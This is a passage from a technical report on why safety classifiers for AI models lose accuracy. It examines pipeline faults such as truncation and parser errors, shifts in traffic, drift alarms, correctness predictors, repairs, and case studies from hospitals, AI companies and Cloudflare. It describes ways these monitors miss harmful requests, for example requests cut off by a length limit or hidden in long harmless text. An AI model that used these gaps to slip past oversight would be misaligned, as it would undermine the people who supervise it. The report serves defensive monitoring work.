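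Suppose the classifier used to receive 1,000 logs a month with no visible request, and 10 of them came from harmful conversations. The length limit then removes the harmful requests from another 100 logs, so the harmful share of logs with no visible request rises from 1% to 10% (110 of 1,100). The inputs, labels and scores would be the same if 100 users had instead put those requests into images. The limit on inference described at the start therefore remains even with labelled data, because the team can learn that the classifier is missing harmful requests but not why.

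Cai and colleagues' second term also includes the effects of other causes. If a parser starts to misread verdicts, neither P(X) nor P(Y|X) changes, but the recorded error on each input rises and the formula attributes the increase to concept shift. A stricter labeller has the same effect. A probe takes activations as inputs, so updating the guarded model can change P(X) even if users send exactly what they sent before.

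A simple change in traffic can also affect both parts of the split. Suppose the harmful share of conversations rises from 1% to 2% while attackers write as they always have. If a phrase is ten times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones, the chance that a conversation containing it is harmful goes from 9% to 17%. The increase in attackers therefore appears in the analysis partly as a change in inputs and partly as a change in their meaning.

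Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show why the data can't identify the cause in such cases. A model predicts Y as φ times X. In one world, Y causes X and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, X causes Y and the average of X moves by the same amount. The mean squared error rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both, but the correct explanation is a change in Y in the first and a change in X in the second. They conclude that the analyst has to know the causal graph beforehand.

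For safety classifiers, the causal graph is debatable. *Causality matters in medical imaging* suggests asking whether editing the image would have changed its label. Editing a conversation would change a labeller's verdict, so the text causes that label. But if the label is meant to capture the user's intent, editing the conversation wouldn't change it, because intent is a cause of the text.

Newer methods refine the split without removing this problem. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for finding subgroups that an average would hide. It tests whether covariate or concept shift has caused a large loss in any sizeable subgroup, then looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. It doesn't require a detailed causal graph. A variable remains a candidate unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset can leave many candidates.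 For a safety classifier, including the software version among the variables would let the procedure find a loss confined to one version.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) searches for the smallest set of features whose relation to the label must have changed. It also cites earlier work that found concept shift to be the main cause of lost performance across many datasets. A broken data feed can also look like concept shift, so that finding doesn't show that the world changed more than the software did. In banking, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk* (2026) tests for a change in composition, then for covariate shift, and attributes whatever remains to the model itself. A broken feed could fall into any of those three categories. *TRACE* (2026) instead examines the change in error when a retrained model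 replaces an old one.

### Reproducing a known fault on old data

Leest and colleagues' 2026 method separates pipeline changes from changes in the user population, but it relies on outside evidence. The team records signs of pipeline faults, such as how often a join fails or how old a snapshot is. It then imposes the same faults on old, labelled data, reweights those data to resemble current users, and measures how the model performs. The reweighting uses only variables that the faults haven't affected.

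A safety-classifier team could do this without storing any current conversations. In the truncation example from the previous section, long conversations made up 20% of harmful traffic at launch and now make up 30%. Suppose the team has only its labelled launch conversations, a count of current conversations by length and a record that the live path cuts the long ones. It cuts the long launch conversations the same way and rescores them. Recall is then 38% on long conversations and 98% on short ones. Weighting these by the current shares gives 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 38% = 80%, the same as a full replay gave. Without the cut, recall is 68% on long conversations and 89% overall, so the pipeline's truncation currently lowers recall by nine points.

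That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the share of long conversations has changed by the same amount among harmful conversations as among all conversations. This may be false, and the team can only count lengths across all conversations. The second is that long attacks are as easy to recognise today as they were at launch. If attackers have invented something new, the team can't detect it by studying old conversations.

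In the researchers' tests, reproducing both kinds of change usually gave the best estimates. When data went missing in the 12 datasets of one benchmark, this method's estimates of F1 were off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. But when data went missing in a set of loans, assuming no change gave an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for reproducing both changes.

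Another simulation followed the streaming model through 12 weeks with several faults at once. In the sixth week, one join was failing for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little, so the size of a fault was a poor guide to the damage it did. In the eighth week, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that none of the inserted faults had caused. The share of users who left had almost doubled since the week before.

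These results depend on the team correctly identifying the faults it reproduces. They also come from simulated faults in tables of numbers and categories. Nobody has published a comparable test on language-model classifiers.

### Drift alarms for safety classifiers

Even if scores can't identify a cause, they can tell a team when to start looking. Leong tested an alarm based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares recent scores with a fixed reference sample. If F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, the statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

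D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or harmful requests in a mixture of languages. Leong set each alarm's threshold using 50 streams without a change. The experiment covered four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions, or 800 runs in total.

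The alarm detected the change in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). A run counted as a detection only if the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without one. The alarm eventually went off in all 800 runs, so the 106 failures were false alarms, not missed changes. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay varied with the classifier and the change, from about 24 prompts for a DeBERTa classifier (a small fine-tuned model) on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on mixed languages.

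The test measures whether the alarm detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that correctly gave the new prompts high scores would set off the alarm. If a pipeline removed harmful requests, harmful conversations would score like harmless ones, and the alarm might not go off.

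One of the five changes mixed the two causes. Leong hid harmful passages inside long, harmless text, but the test software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage completely in 200 of the 300 prompts. The alarm still went off because the surrounding harmless text produced different scores from the reference prompts, and Leong could not have learned of the cut from the alarm.

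Changes in live traffic are also much smaller than a switch to mostly harmful prompts. If a share ε of traffic changes from one kind to another, D changes by at most ε, apart from random noise. So when the harmful share of traffic doubles from 1% to 2%, D rises by at most 0.01. But D between two samples of 100 scores from identical traffic will be about 0.19 or more 5% of the time. In Leong's simulation of a steady trickle of new prompts, those prompts had to make up 20% of the stream for the alarm to detect the change in at least 80% of runs.

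Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also causes false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, the false alarm rate for the DeBERTa classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong had first removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. Live traffic would contain prompts like those, so an alarm calibrated on benchmark data could do even worse on live traffic.

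CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, is more sensitive to slow changes. In the simulation, it could detect new prompts that made up 4% of the stream after about 930 prompts. On mixed harmless traffic, however, its false alarm rate hardly changed in one of Leong's experiments and reached 100% in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results.

The four classifiers' alarms went off on 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged streams of 500 prompts. A service with a million conversations a day handles 2,000 such streams, so even the lowest rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day. Larger windows and fewer checks would reduce that number.

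### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to predict whether each verdict is correct. The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute, because it can stay high when the classifier is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) studies such models for services where privacy rules forbid people to read users' messages. The second model takes the text and the classifier's verdict as input, and learns from labelled public data.

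To see whether the predictions carry over to new data, the researchers used 13 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless prompts, and always tested on a dataset left out of training. The table shows the best result for each of three guard models. "Always trust" means predicting that every verdict is correct, so its accuracy equals the guard's.

| Guard model | Always trust | GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten examples | Best fine-tuned model |
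|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 76% |

The gains were uneven. For Granite Guardian, two of the three GPT-5.4 versions did better than always trusting the guard on 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was OpenOrca, the only purely harmless dataset and probably the closest to everyday traffic. For two of the three guards, a fine-tuned Llama model did worse than always trusting the guard.

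Live traffic is a harder test because most verdicts there are correct. The classifier in this report's opening example made 119 mistakes in 10,000 conversations, so assuming that every verdict was correct would be right 98.8% of the time. A correctness model that was right 84% of the time would be far less accurate.

The ranking of verdicts transferred better than the probabilities. The best fine-tuned model separated correct verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78, but its predicted probabilities that a verdict was correct differed from the actual frequencies by about 21 percentage points on average. These errors would partly cancel in an estimate of overall accuracy if they ran in opposite directions, but that isn't guaranteed. Faulkner and colleagues advise against using the predictions to estimate a guard's overall accuracy. The predictions are also too inaccurate to measure a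 gap of a few points.

A team can still use the ranking to select which verdicts to keep. By keeping only those ranked most likely to be correct, the researchers could retain 38% to 52% of all verdicts, depending on the guard, with an error rate of 15% among those kept. A team could send the rest to a stronger model. If the team is allowed to read some conversations, it could also sample low-ranked verdicts more heavily, provided it records each verdict's chance of selection.

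Some services don't allow even another model to read the text. For these, the researchers reduced each prompt to a string of 3,072 bits with added noise. Predictions made from these strings ranged from 0.5 points less accurate to 3.1 points more accurate than always accepting the guard's verdict.

A correctness model that receives only the classifier's copy of a conversation can't detect that the live path has removed a request, and neither can a human labeller. The model could detect the classifier's miss if it received the whole conversation at the time of the decision, before the service deleted it. But the team could then also run the conversation through the offline path and keep only the live and offline scores, which would measure the pipeline's effect directly.

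## Which repairs suit which cause

The right repair depends on why the classifier's accuracy fell. Retraining is appropriate when users now send different content and the logs record it correctly. Fixing the live data pipeline is appropriate when the classifier would still do well if it received the right text.

| Repair | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the live path | The classifier receives or returns something different from what developers tested | New attacks still get through |
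| Reset the threshold | Scores have moved but still rank harmful items above harmless ones | The number of flags changes, but the classifier separates harm no better |
| Reweight old labelled data | Familiar kinds of content have become more or less common | The new threshold can be worse than the old one |
| Collect fresh labels and retrain | The content has changed and the logs are accurate | The classifier learns the fault |

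### Retraining on a fault

In the earlier example, a length limit hid the requests that followed some server logs, and the harmful share of server logs with no visible request rose from 10 in 1,000 to 110 in 1,100. Suppose the team sees recall fall and assumes that attackers have changed their methods. It labels the full conversations but retrains the classifier on the shortened text in its records.

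The retrained classifier gives a log with nothing after it a 10% chance of being harmful instead of 1%. If the threshold is 0.05, the system now flags all 1,100 logs, which catches the 110 harmful ones but also blocks 990 harmless ones. When an engineer later finds and removes the length limit, the system still flags the 1,000 logs that really have nothing after them, although only 10 are harmful, and the team has to retrain again.

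If the labellers also read only the shortened text, they mark the logs as harmless. Retraining then teaches the classifier to pass them with more confidence.

ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes a case based on a real outage at Google. Engineers retrained a model every day on the previous day's queries. A call that fetched data began to fail for some queries and returned the error code −1 instead of the true value. The input was an integer, so −1 looked valid, and the faulty live data became training data.

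One safeguard is to block retraining while the inputs look faulty. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests such a policy, because corrupted data and real change can have the same effect on the error rate. The policy retrains only after an alarm, and only if there are enough labels and a measured loss of accuracy. The new model must then pass a trial on live traffic. If inputs freeze, go missing or move far from their usual range during the trial, the policy discards the new model and normally blocks retraining until 200 inputs in a row look clean.

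The results are only weak evidence against such caution. On airline records with a permanent, hard-to-detect corruption, the cautious policy got about 56% of predictions right, while a policy that retrained at every alarm got about 61%. But the gap was slightly larger on the same records without the corruption, so the corruption can't explain it. The cautious policy also retrained less often and on fewer examples. Because the corruption lasted until the end of the data, the experiment couldn't show what happens to a retrained model after a repair.

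In another stream, a temporary corruption was followed by a real change. The cautious policy made about 200 more correct predictions, out of roughly 45,000, than retraining at every alarm, but about 390 fewer than retraining on a fixed schedule. The policies differed in several ways, so this is weak evidence for blocking retraining.

If the live pipeline's output will always differ from the training data, the right repair is to train the classifier on that output. For example, if a classifier must always score half-written answers, its developers should train it on half-written answers.

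### Repairing the pipeline

The most direct pipeline repair is to use the same code in testing and in live use. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a system for detecting money laundering, defines each of its 29 inputs once and compiles the definitions into three programs, for historical, streaming and live data. Its developers also test whether the three programs agree. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) uses one versioned configuration, in both training and live use, to build the input for a language model that scores job candidates. A safety-classifier team could do the same for its chat template, length limit and role markers.

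Shared code doesn't help if the data entering it are wrong. Google advises developers to check training and live data against the same schema, which lists the permitted types and values. It also advises them to monitor separately what a schema can't cover, such as the share of missing values. The −1 in the outage would have passed a schema check, but a sudden rise in the share of −1s would have been noticeable.

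Logging the inputs that the classifier scored removes the need to reconstruct them for training. *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that saves the raw inputs used in live requests and builds training prompts from them with the same templates. More than 99% of its inputs matched between live use and training. Even so, if a prompt combined 20 inputs and each had an independent 1% chance of a mismatch, about 18% of prompts would contain at least one mismatch.

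Full logs take up a lot of storage because they save the same history repeatedly. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) identifies this repetition as a storage and data-transfer bottleneck. Full logs for a classifier that rereads the whole conversation at every turn would have the same problem. For a conversation of 50 equally long turns, saving the full input each time would store 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 turns' worth of text instead of 50.

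According to *USDB* (2026), ByteDance had often seen models improve in offline training and then do worse in live tests, and it names inconsistent user histories as a primary cause. Its solution is to save only the most recent actions and some timestamps, then rebuild the rest from historical data. Because a record can arrive late and still carry an early timestamp, the system also tracks which version of the data the live model saw.

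A store that can reproduce its contents at any past moment also prevents a classifier from training on information it won't have in live use. For example, a classifier might use the number of times an account has been flagged. If developers look up that number a month after a conversation they are using as a training example, it may include the flag from that same conversation. The classifier's offline results would then overstate how well it works in live use.

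A team still needs to know how late the live data are to look up values from the right moment. DoorDash, the delivery company, built its training data assuming that customer information was one day old, but its live logs showed that most values were two to three days old at prediction time. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that shared code and correctly timed lookups don't measure the delay that remains once both are in place.

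Most of the evidence on how much these repairs help comes from recommendation systems. *Memory Layer* (2026) found that prediction error differed by 5% to 12% between training and live use, and attributed the gap to outdated item data, different data sources and missing cache entries. Such repairs could at most close that gap. *TFX*, which describes Google's machine-learning platform, reports that app installs in the Google Play store rose 2% after the platform was introduced. Google credits better analysis of data and models for the increase, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of consistent code.

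When the live system in *Memory Layer* couldn't find an item in its cache, one fallback gave the item a fixed negative score, which effectively removed it from the ranking. Safety classifier software that records a guard model's unreadable reply as "safe" also substitutes a default value for a missing result. The software should instead record a failure, then retry with a higher token limit or send the conversation to another classifier. The extra attempt adds delay, but recording failures lets the team count them separately from harmful conversations that the classifier judged safe.

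Limiting the model to a single output token, as the job-candidate system does, removes the need for a parser but also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. A model that must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will return one of them even if its input is garbled, so the team should still check how much probability the model assigned to those two words before the restriction.

Probes need to be tested after every update to the guarded model. The team can run stored, labelled conversations through the new model and compare the probe's scores with the old ones. If the probe still ranks the conversations in the same order, resetting the threshold is enough, as in the first phase of Shire and Kim's study. If it doesn't, the team needs to train a new probe, which Duan found usually recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. Both repairs can reuse existing labels if those labels apply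 to the user's request and not to the old model's answer.

### Refitting for new kinds of harm

When traffic really has changed, the main burden of a repair is labeling data. Sandoval and Topcu designed their verdict-flipping add-on, regime-conditional verification, to need few labels. It leaves the safety classifier unchanged and adds small probes that take the classifier's activations as input. Because a wrong "safe" verdict always misses harm and a wrong "unsafe" verdict always blocks something harmless, the method trains a separate probe for each verdict. The probe estimates the probability that the verdict is correct, and the system reverses the verdict if the estimate is below 0.5.

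Separate probes agreed with the labels more often than one shared probe did in all 60 comparisons. For Llama-Guard-3 on one dataset, the reversals caught 70% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed, but the share of safe items blocked rose from 4.9% to 8.0%.

The same estimates trigger an alarm when low values become more common than in ordinary traffic. The team then labels 300 fresh items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. It accepts the new probes if recall has fallen by no more than five percentage points and the false positive rate has risen by no more than five. Otherwise it labels more items, up to 1,200 in four rounds, and if the probes still fail the test, it fine-tunes the classifier.

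The researchers simulated 100 episodes by adding new categories of harm to recorded traffic. Refitted probes met the standard in 79 of them, and the median episode used 600 labels. With every available label, up to 3,720 per episode, the probes met it in 87. Refitting can in principle handle attacks too unfamiliar for weekly self-training, which depends on the detector's own labels.

A refit can meet the standard without improving the classifier. Among the 79 accepted repairs, recall rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. The test is also coarse. One test set of 300 items contained 47 harmful ones, so each affected recall by about two points, and two or three could decide the outcome.

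The researchers fine-tuned the classifier for one failed episode. Training took about six minutes on one GPU and raised the classifier's own recall by 6.3 points, but also increased wrongful blocking. With refitted probes, recall was 79.1% after fine-tuning and 78.6% without it. On a larger test set of 2,820 items, even the original classifier met the standard, so the episode may not have needed a repair.

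The alarm went off in 14 of 90 streams with no change, and each false alarm would start a round of labelling. After a successful repair, the new mixture of traffic also becomes the alarm's baseline. The researchers tested five sequences of successive attacks, and two ended with an attack that set off no alarm. In the longest sequence, attacks by then made up more than half of the baseline traffic.

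### If a pipeline fault sets off the alarm

Sandoval and Topcu simulated only changes in traffic, but the design of their loop suggests that it would respond to a pipeline fault by refitting the probes and leaving the fault in place. Suppose a software update changes the chat template. Activations shift in every conversation, the probes' estimates become unreliable and the alarm goes off. The team labels a sample and refits the probes to the new activations, which probably still contain the information they need. The repair uses about 600 labels and passes its test. When someone eventually corrects the template, the activations move back and the new probes no longer fit.

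The loop would do worse with the length limit. If labellers read the full conversations, they would find that about 10% of the bare logs are harmful. A well-calibrated probe would estimate that a "safe" verdict on such a log is 90% likely to be correct. The system reverses a verdict only when that estimate is below 50%, so it would still miss the harmful logs. The team could use up 1,500 labels, including the test items, and then fine-tune the classifier on the same shortened text.

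If labellers read only the shortened text, they find nothing wrong, so the repair passes its test and the alarm starts to treat shortened conversations as normal. To avoid this, the team can send its reference inputs through the live path before labelling anything, and stop the loop if the scores for those inputs have changed.

### Reweighting and its limits

If familiar kinds of content have only become more or less common, a team can reuse its old labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems that accept a prediction only when its score is high enough. It measures precision, here the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and coverage, the share of traffic on which the system accepts a prediction. A safety team could send the rest to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

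One experiment used a system that sorts customer requests by topic and increased the share of requests that fit no topic to 30%. To correct for such a change, each old example of kind y gets the weight

w(y) = new share of y / old share of y.

If requests that fit no topic made up 6.25% of the old data, as in the paper's evaluation pool, raising their share to 30% would give each a weight of 30/6.25 = 4.8 and every other request a weight of 70/93.75 ≈ 0.75. The system then chooses its threshold again using the weighted data.

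| Response to the change | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 0.753 | not reported |
| Reweight with the true shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Reweight with estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |

With the true shares, precision recovered, but the system accepted fewer than half of its predictions. With estimated shares, which a team running a live system would usually have to use, precision stayed below the paper's default target of 0.90.

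Reweighting can't help when the inputs look the same but the outcomes change. Every kind of input is as common as before, so every weight equals 1 and the threshold doesn't move. One simulation of this turned some confident, correct predictions into errors. With a 5% change, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 at a coverage of 0.517. With a 10% change, the system found no threshold that met its target, so it accepted nothing.

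Such changes are also hard to notice. With a 2.5% change, the paper's monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of runs. A parser that starts to misread some verdicts would produce the same pattern of unchanged inputs and new errors. If the team relied on fresh labels in that case, it would give up about half its coverage for a fault that an engineer could fix with no loss of coverage.

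Proving that a repair worked also requires labels. Priye and colleagues calculate how many accepted predictions a team must check to certify a precision of at least 0.90. If the true error rate is 5%, the team must check 179 predictions for an 80% chance of certifying it. Certifying 50 separate groups, such as categories of harm, takes 450 predictions per group. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% limit, that rises to 13,407 per group.

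### Choosing what to repair first

A team that has found several pipeline faults can estimate the gain from repairing each one by extending the method Leest and colleagues use to estimate current performance. For each fault, the team runs the test on old, reweighted data twice, once with all the current faults and once with only that fault removed. The difference between the two results is the estimated gain.

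The weights can change how repairs rank. In the ninth week of the music-streaming simulation, correcting an error in currency units would have helped the most. The weighted estimate ranked this repair first but understated the gain. Without the weights, the same repair appeared to make the model slightly worse.

A correct repair can also lower a performance measure. In the twelfth week, refreshing outdated listening data raised precision but lowered recall and the F1 score. A safety classifier could show a similar effect if its team had lowered the threshold to make up for requests cut off by a length limit. Once the classifier received the full text again, the lower threshold would flag too many harmless conversations, and the team would have to raise it.

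## Which cause was larger in documented investigations

According to Meta (2023), the first step in investigating a fall in a model's performance is to find the specific model, infrastructure or traffic-related factor responsible. Meta says this can be difficult, partly because one product may use several models and run several experiments. The most convincing published investigations held either the content or the pipeline fixed. One of these, the hospital study at Michigan, attributed most of the loss in AUROC to the pipeline and most of the loss in Brier score to time. Other investigators inferred the cause from little more than its timing.

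### Changes in hospital record-keeping

In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues studied how the performance of models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, changes over time. Epic's and Dascena's commercial models weren't public, so the researchers built their own with the same kinds of inputs, using the records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each model used 24 hours of data to predict whether sepsis would begin six hours later. The researchers trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients from that period and three later ones.

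In October 2015 the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two versions of the standard list of diagnosis codes. Staff then recorded the same illness under a different code, which was not in the models' training data. For a safety classifier, this would be pipeline shift. To measure the effect of the switch, the researchers removed the nine inputs based on these codes, such as diabetes and hypertension, and retrained the models with all other settings unchanged. The table shows AUROC for the models with Epic's inputs.

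| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, with codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 | 0.204 |
| Neural network, without codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression, with codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.080 |
| Logistic regression, without codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 | 0.082 |

Removing the codes eliminated 0.159 of the neural network's loss of 0.204, or about 78%, but did not reduce the logistic regression's loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that the coding change was a major cause of degradation in the models with Epic's inputs, but their figures support this only for the neural network.

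The network's fall to near chance is also odd. When the researchers trained and tested it on patients from all years, it scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. The codes added almost nothing to the other inputs, so losing them shouldn't have done so much damage. The missing codes may have disturbed how the network used its other inputs, but the researchers didn't test this. Translating the new codes back into the old ones and rescoring the original network would have been a more direct test.

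Even without the codes, the network's AUROC fell by 0.05 between the last two periods. By then, the average recorded onset of sepsis had moved from 9 to 12 hours into the intensive-care stay, and staff were taking fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's recent acquisitions and partnerships could have changed its patients and its practices.

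Some of this remaining loss may come from changes in measurement. The study counted a case as sepsis only if staff suspected an infection, which the researchers inferred from orders for antibiotics and microbiology samples. If staff take a sample later, the recorded onset can shift even if the illness began at the same time. The researchers averaged three runs of each model and gave no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

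An earlier software change at the same hospital had a similar effect. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) describes a 2019 study in which Nestor and colleagues tested models that predict patients' deaths. The models' AUROC fell suddenly in 2008, when the hospital changed its electronic record system. Such a change can give old measurements new names. For example, heart rate appears under item numbers 211 and 220045 in the list of inputs that Yang and colleagues published, and a model that reads raw item numbers would treat these as unrelated measurements.

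Nestor and colleagues eliminated most of the drop by grouping raw entries under shared clinical concepts and training on all earlier years. Regrouping the entries doesn't change the patients, so the improvement is good evidence that the record system caused much of the drop. But training on all earlier years also gives the model more recent patients to learn from, so the record system may not be the only cause.

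Grouping codes doesn't always solve the problem. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) also predicted deaths at Beth Israel Deaconess, after sorting diagnosis codes from both ICD versions into common chapters. The study trained models on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on all 12 years. Both the data and the models' results still fell into two groups that roughly matched the periods before and after the coding change. The timing alone doesn't show that the coding change caused the split, because anything else that changed around 2015 could have produced the same pattern. Anonymisation had also blurred the admission dates by up to a year. All three studies used records from the same hospital, so they are not independent evidence about hospitals in general.

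In a well-known case with the opposite cause, the University of Michigan switched off a sepsis model in April 2020 because of false alerts. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, since many patients suddenly had fevers from a virus. But the article describes no test that held the software fixed, so the explanation rests on timing and medical knowledge.

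### Complaints about coding agents

In late summer and autumn 2025, users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models complained that answers had got worse, and both companies investigated. These cases concern the models rather than safety classifiers, but they show how companies with full access to their own pipelines look for a cause.

In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic attributed the complaints it received to "infrastructure bugs alone". On 5 August, its software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company distributed work across servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble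 than others.

The other two bugs arrived on 25 and 26 August. A misconfiguration occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A compiler fault sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. Engineers isolated this fault in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on Google's TPU chips. Only the hardware differed, so the comparison works like a replay. The fault had existed for months, hidden by a workaround that engineers then removed, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

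There is strong evidence that these bugs existed and damaged answers, but less support for the claim that they explain all the complaints. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the degradation that users reported, and the postmortem gives no measurement of how much of it disappeared after the repairs. Engineers also couldn't reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, although they removed the suspect code as a precaution. Two of the bugs didn't affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. A much smaller rise in complaints among those customers would have supported Anthropic's explanation, but the company published no such comparison.

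According to Anthropic, the evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A prompted classifier that answers with one word can't recover this way, so the same bugs could harm it more.

OpenAI reached a different conclusion about Codex, its coding agent. Complaints had increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September. A dedicated group spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Several tests changed one part of the pipeline and kept the tasks or requests the same.

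| What OpenAI varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Version of the software that turns requests into tokens, over several months | Two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, with no effect on performance |
| Version of the Codex command-line program | Equal performance; one version used about 10% fewer tokens |
| Type of hardware | Slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI removed |
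| Web search | No loss of performance |
| Two months of changes to the prompt | No loss of performance |

The group also found a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce. The bug made some answers switch language halfway through, but OpenAI believes it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

People had also changed how they used Codex. They were connecting more outside tools, and a growing share of sessions relied on "compaction", in which Codex summarises a long conversation, clears it and continues from the summary. OpenAI confirmed in tests that performance falls as the number of summaries in a session rises. Tibo found no single large issue that would explain a steady decline, and attributed the complaints to a combination of changed behaviour and smaller faults.

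Compaction involves both causes. OpenAI's software discards the original text, but only in sessions long enough to need it. As with the truncated prompts in the replay example, the loss requires both the software and the long sessions, so how much is attributed to pipeline or traffic depends on which one an analyst changes first. OpenAI gave no figure for either.

The token comparison is the strongest part of this investigation because it would reveal a changed input even if the change barely affected answers. The performance tests are less conclusive because Anthropic's evaluations had missed three real bugs only weeks earlier. The evidence about users is weaker still, because OpenAI observed that their habits had changed but didn't report running older sessions through the current system to see whether they would have gone better.

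Growth in use could also have produced complaints without any decline. If one session in 1,000 goes badly, an increase from one million to two million sessions raises the number of bad sessions from 1,000 to 2,000.

### A bot detector and a suspected attack

Cloudflare's machine-learning model for detecting bots is closer to a safety classifier. It scores each request to the many websites on Cloudflare's network to help customers block bots. The model depends on a file listing its input features, which Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes to respond to new kinds of bots. On 18 November 2025 that file caused an outage lasting several hours, which Cloudflare (2025) described the same day.

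At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file retrieved column names without specifying a database, so under the new permissions it began to return duplicate columns from a second one. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file over the software's limit of 200.

Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its software at the time. The fault made the newer version crash and return error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers' blocking rules treated that score as a sign of a bot, so they would have blocked large numbers of real visitors. Because every request got the same score, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.5 and could not tell bots from people, but it produced no error message.

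Engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. The network was recovering and failing because only part of the database had received the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad. During the first hour and a half, the team tried measures such as manipulating traffic and limiting accounts.

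The deciding evidence was that restoring an earlier version of the file fixed the network while visitors kept sending requests, so a change in traffic is a very unlikely cause. The inference is strong, but it applies to a sudden outage. A fault that lowered recall by three points would not have caused error pages or led to an emergency meeting.

This case also shows how traffic shift can lead indirectly to pipeline shift. Cloudflare updates the file often because bots keep changing, and each update could spread a fault across its network. A company that changes its safety classifier's prompts or rules every week to keep up with attackers runs a similar risk.

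### Improvements that disappear in live tests

Companies that recommend products or advertisements often investigate a related problem, in which a new model beats the old one offline but not in live use. At Pinterest, new models for predicting whether an advertisement would lead to a purchase or similar action had 20% to 45% less error offline. In live tests, they performed the same as the old models or worse, according to daily.dev's *Bridging the gap*.

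The engineers first ruled out mistakes in the offline evaluation, differences in which advertisements users had seen, and timeouts. They then found two pipeline faults, which sysdesign-wiki's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) also describes. In the first, some inputs in the training logs didn't reach the live model. In the second, the embeddings of a user's request and an advertisement came from different versions, which makes the model's comparison of them unreliable. A probe has the same problem when it reads activations from an updated model.

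Pinterest's live tests compared old and new models over the same period, so a change in users over time can't easily explain why the expected improvement didn't appear. But the lack of improvement doesn't show that performance declined, because the existing model could still have been working as well as ever.

*How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024) reports that DoorDash reduced the gap between offline and live AUROC from 4.3% to 0.76%, and points to the consistency and freshness of the live model's inputs. If fixing those inputs produced the whole reduction, the data pipeline accounted for at least 82% of the original gap.

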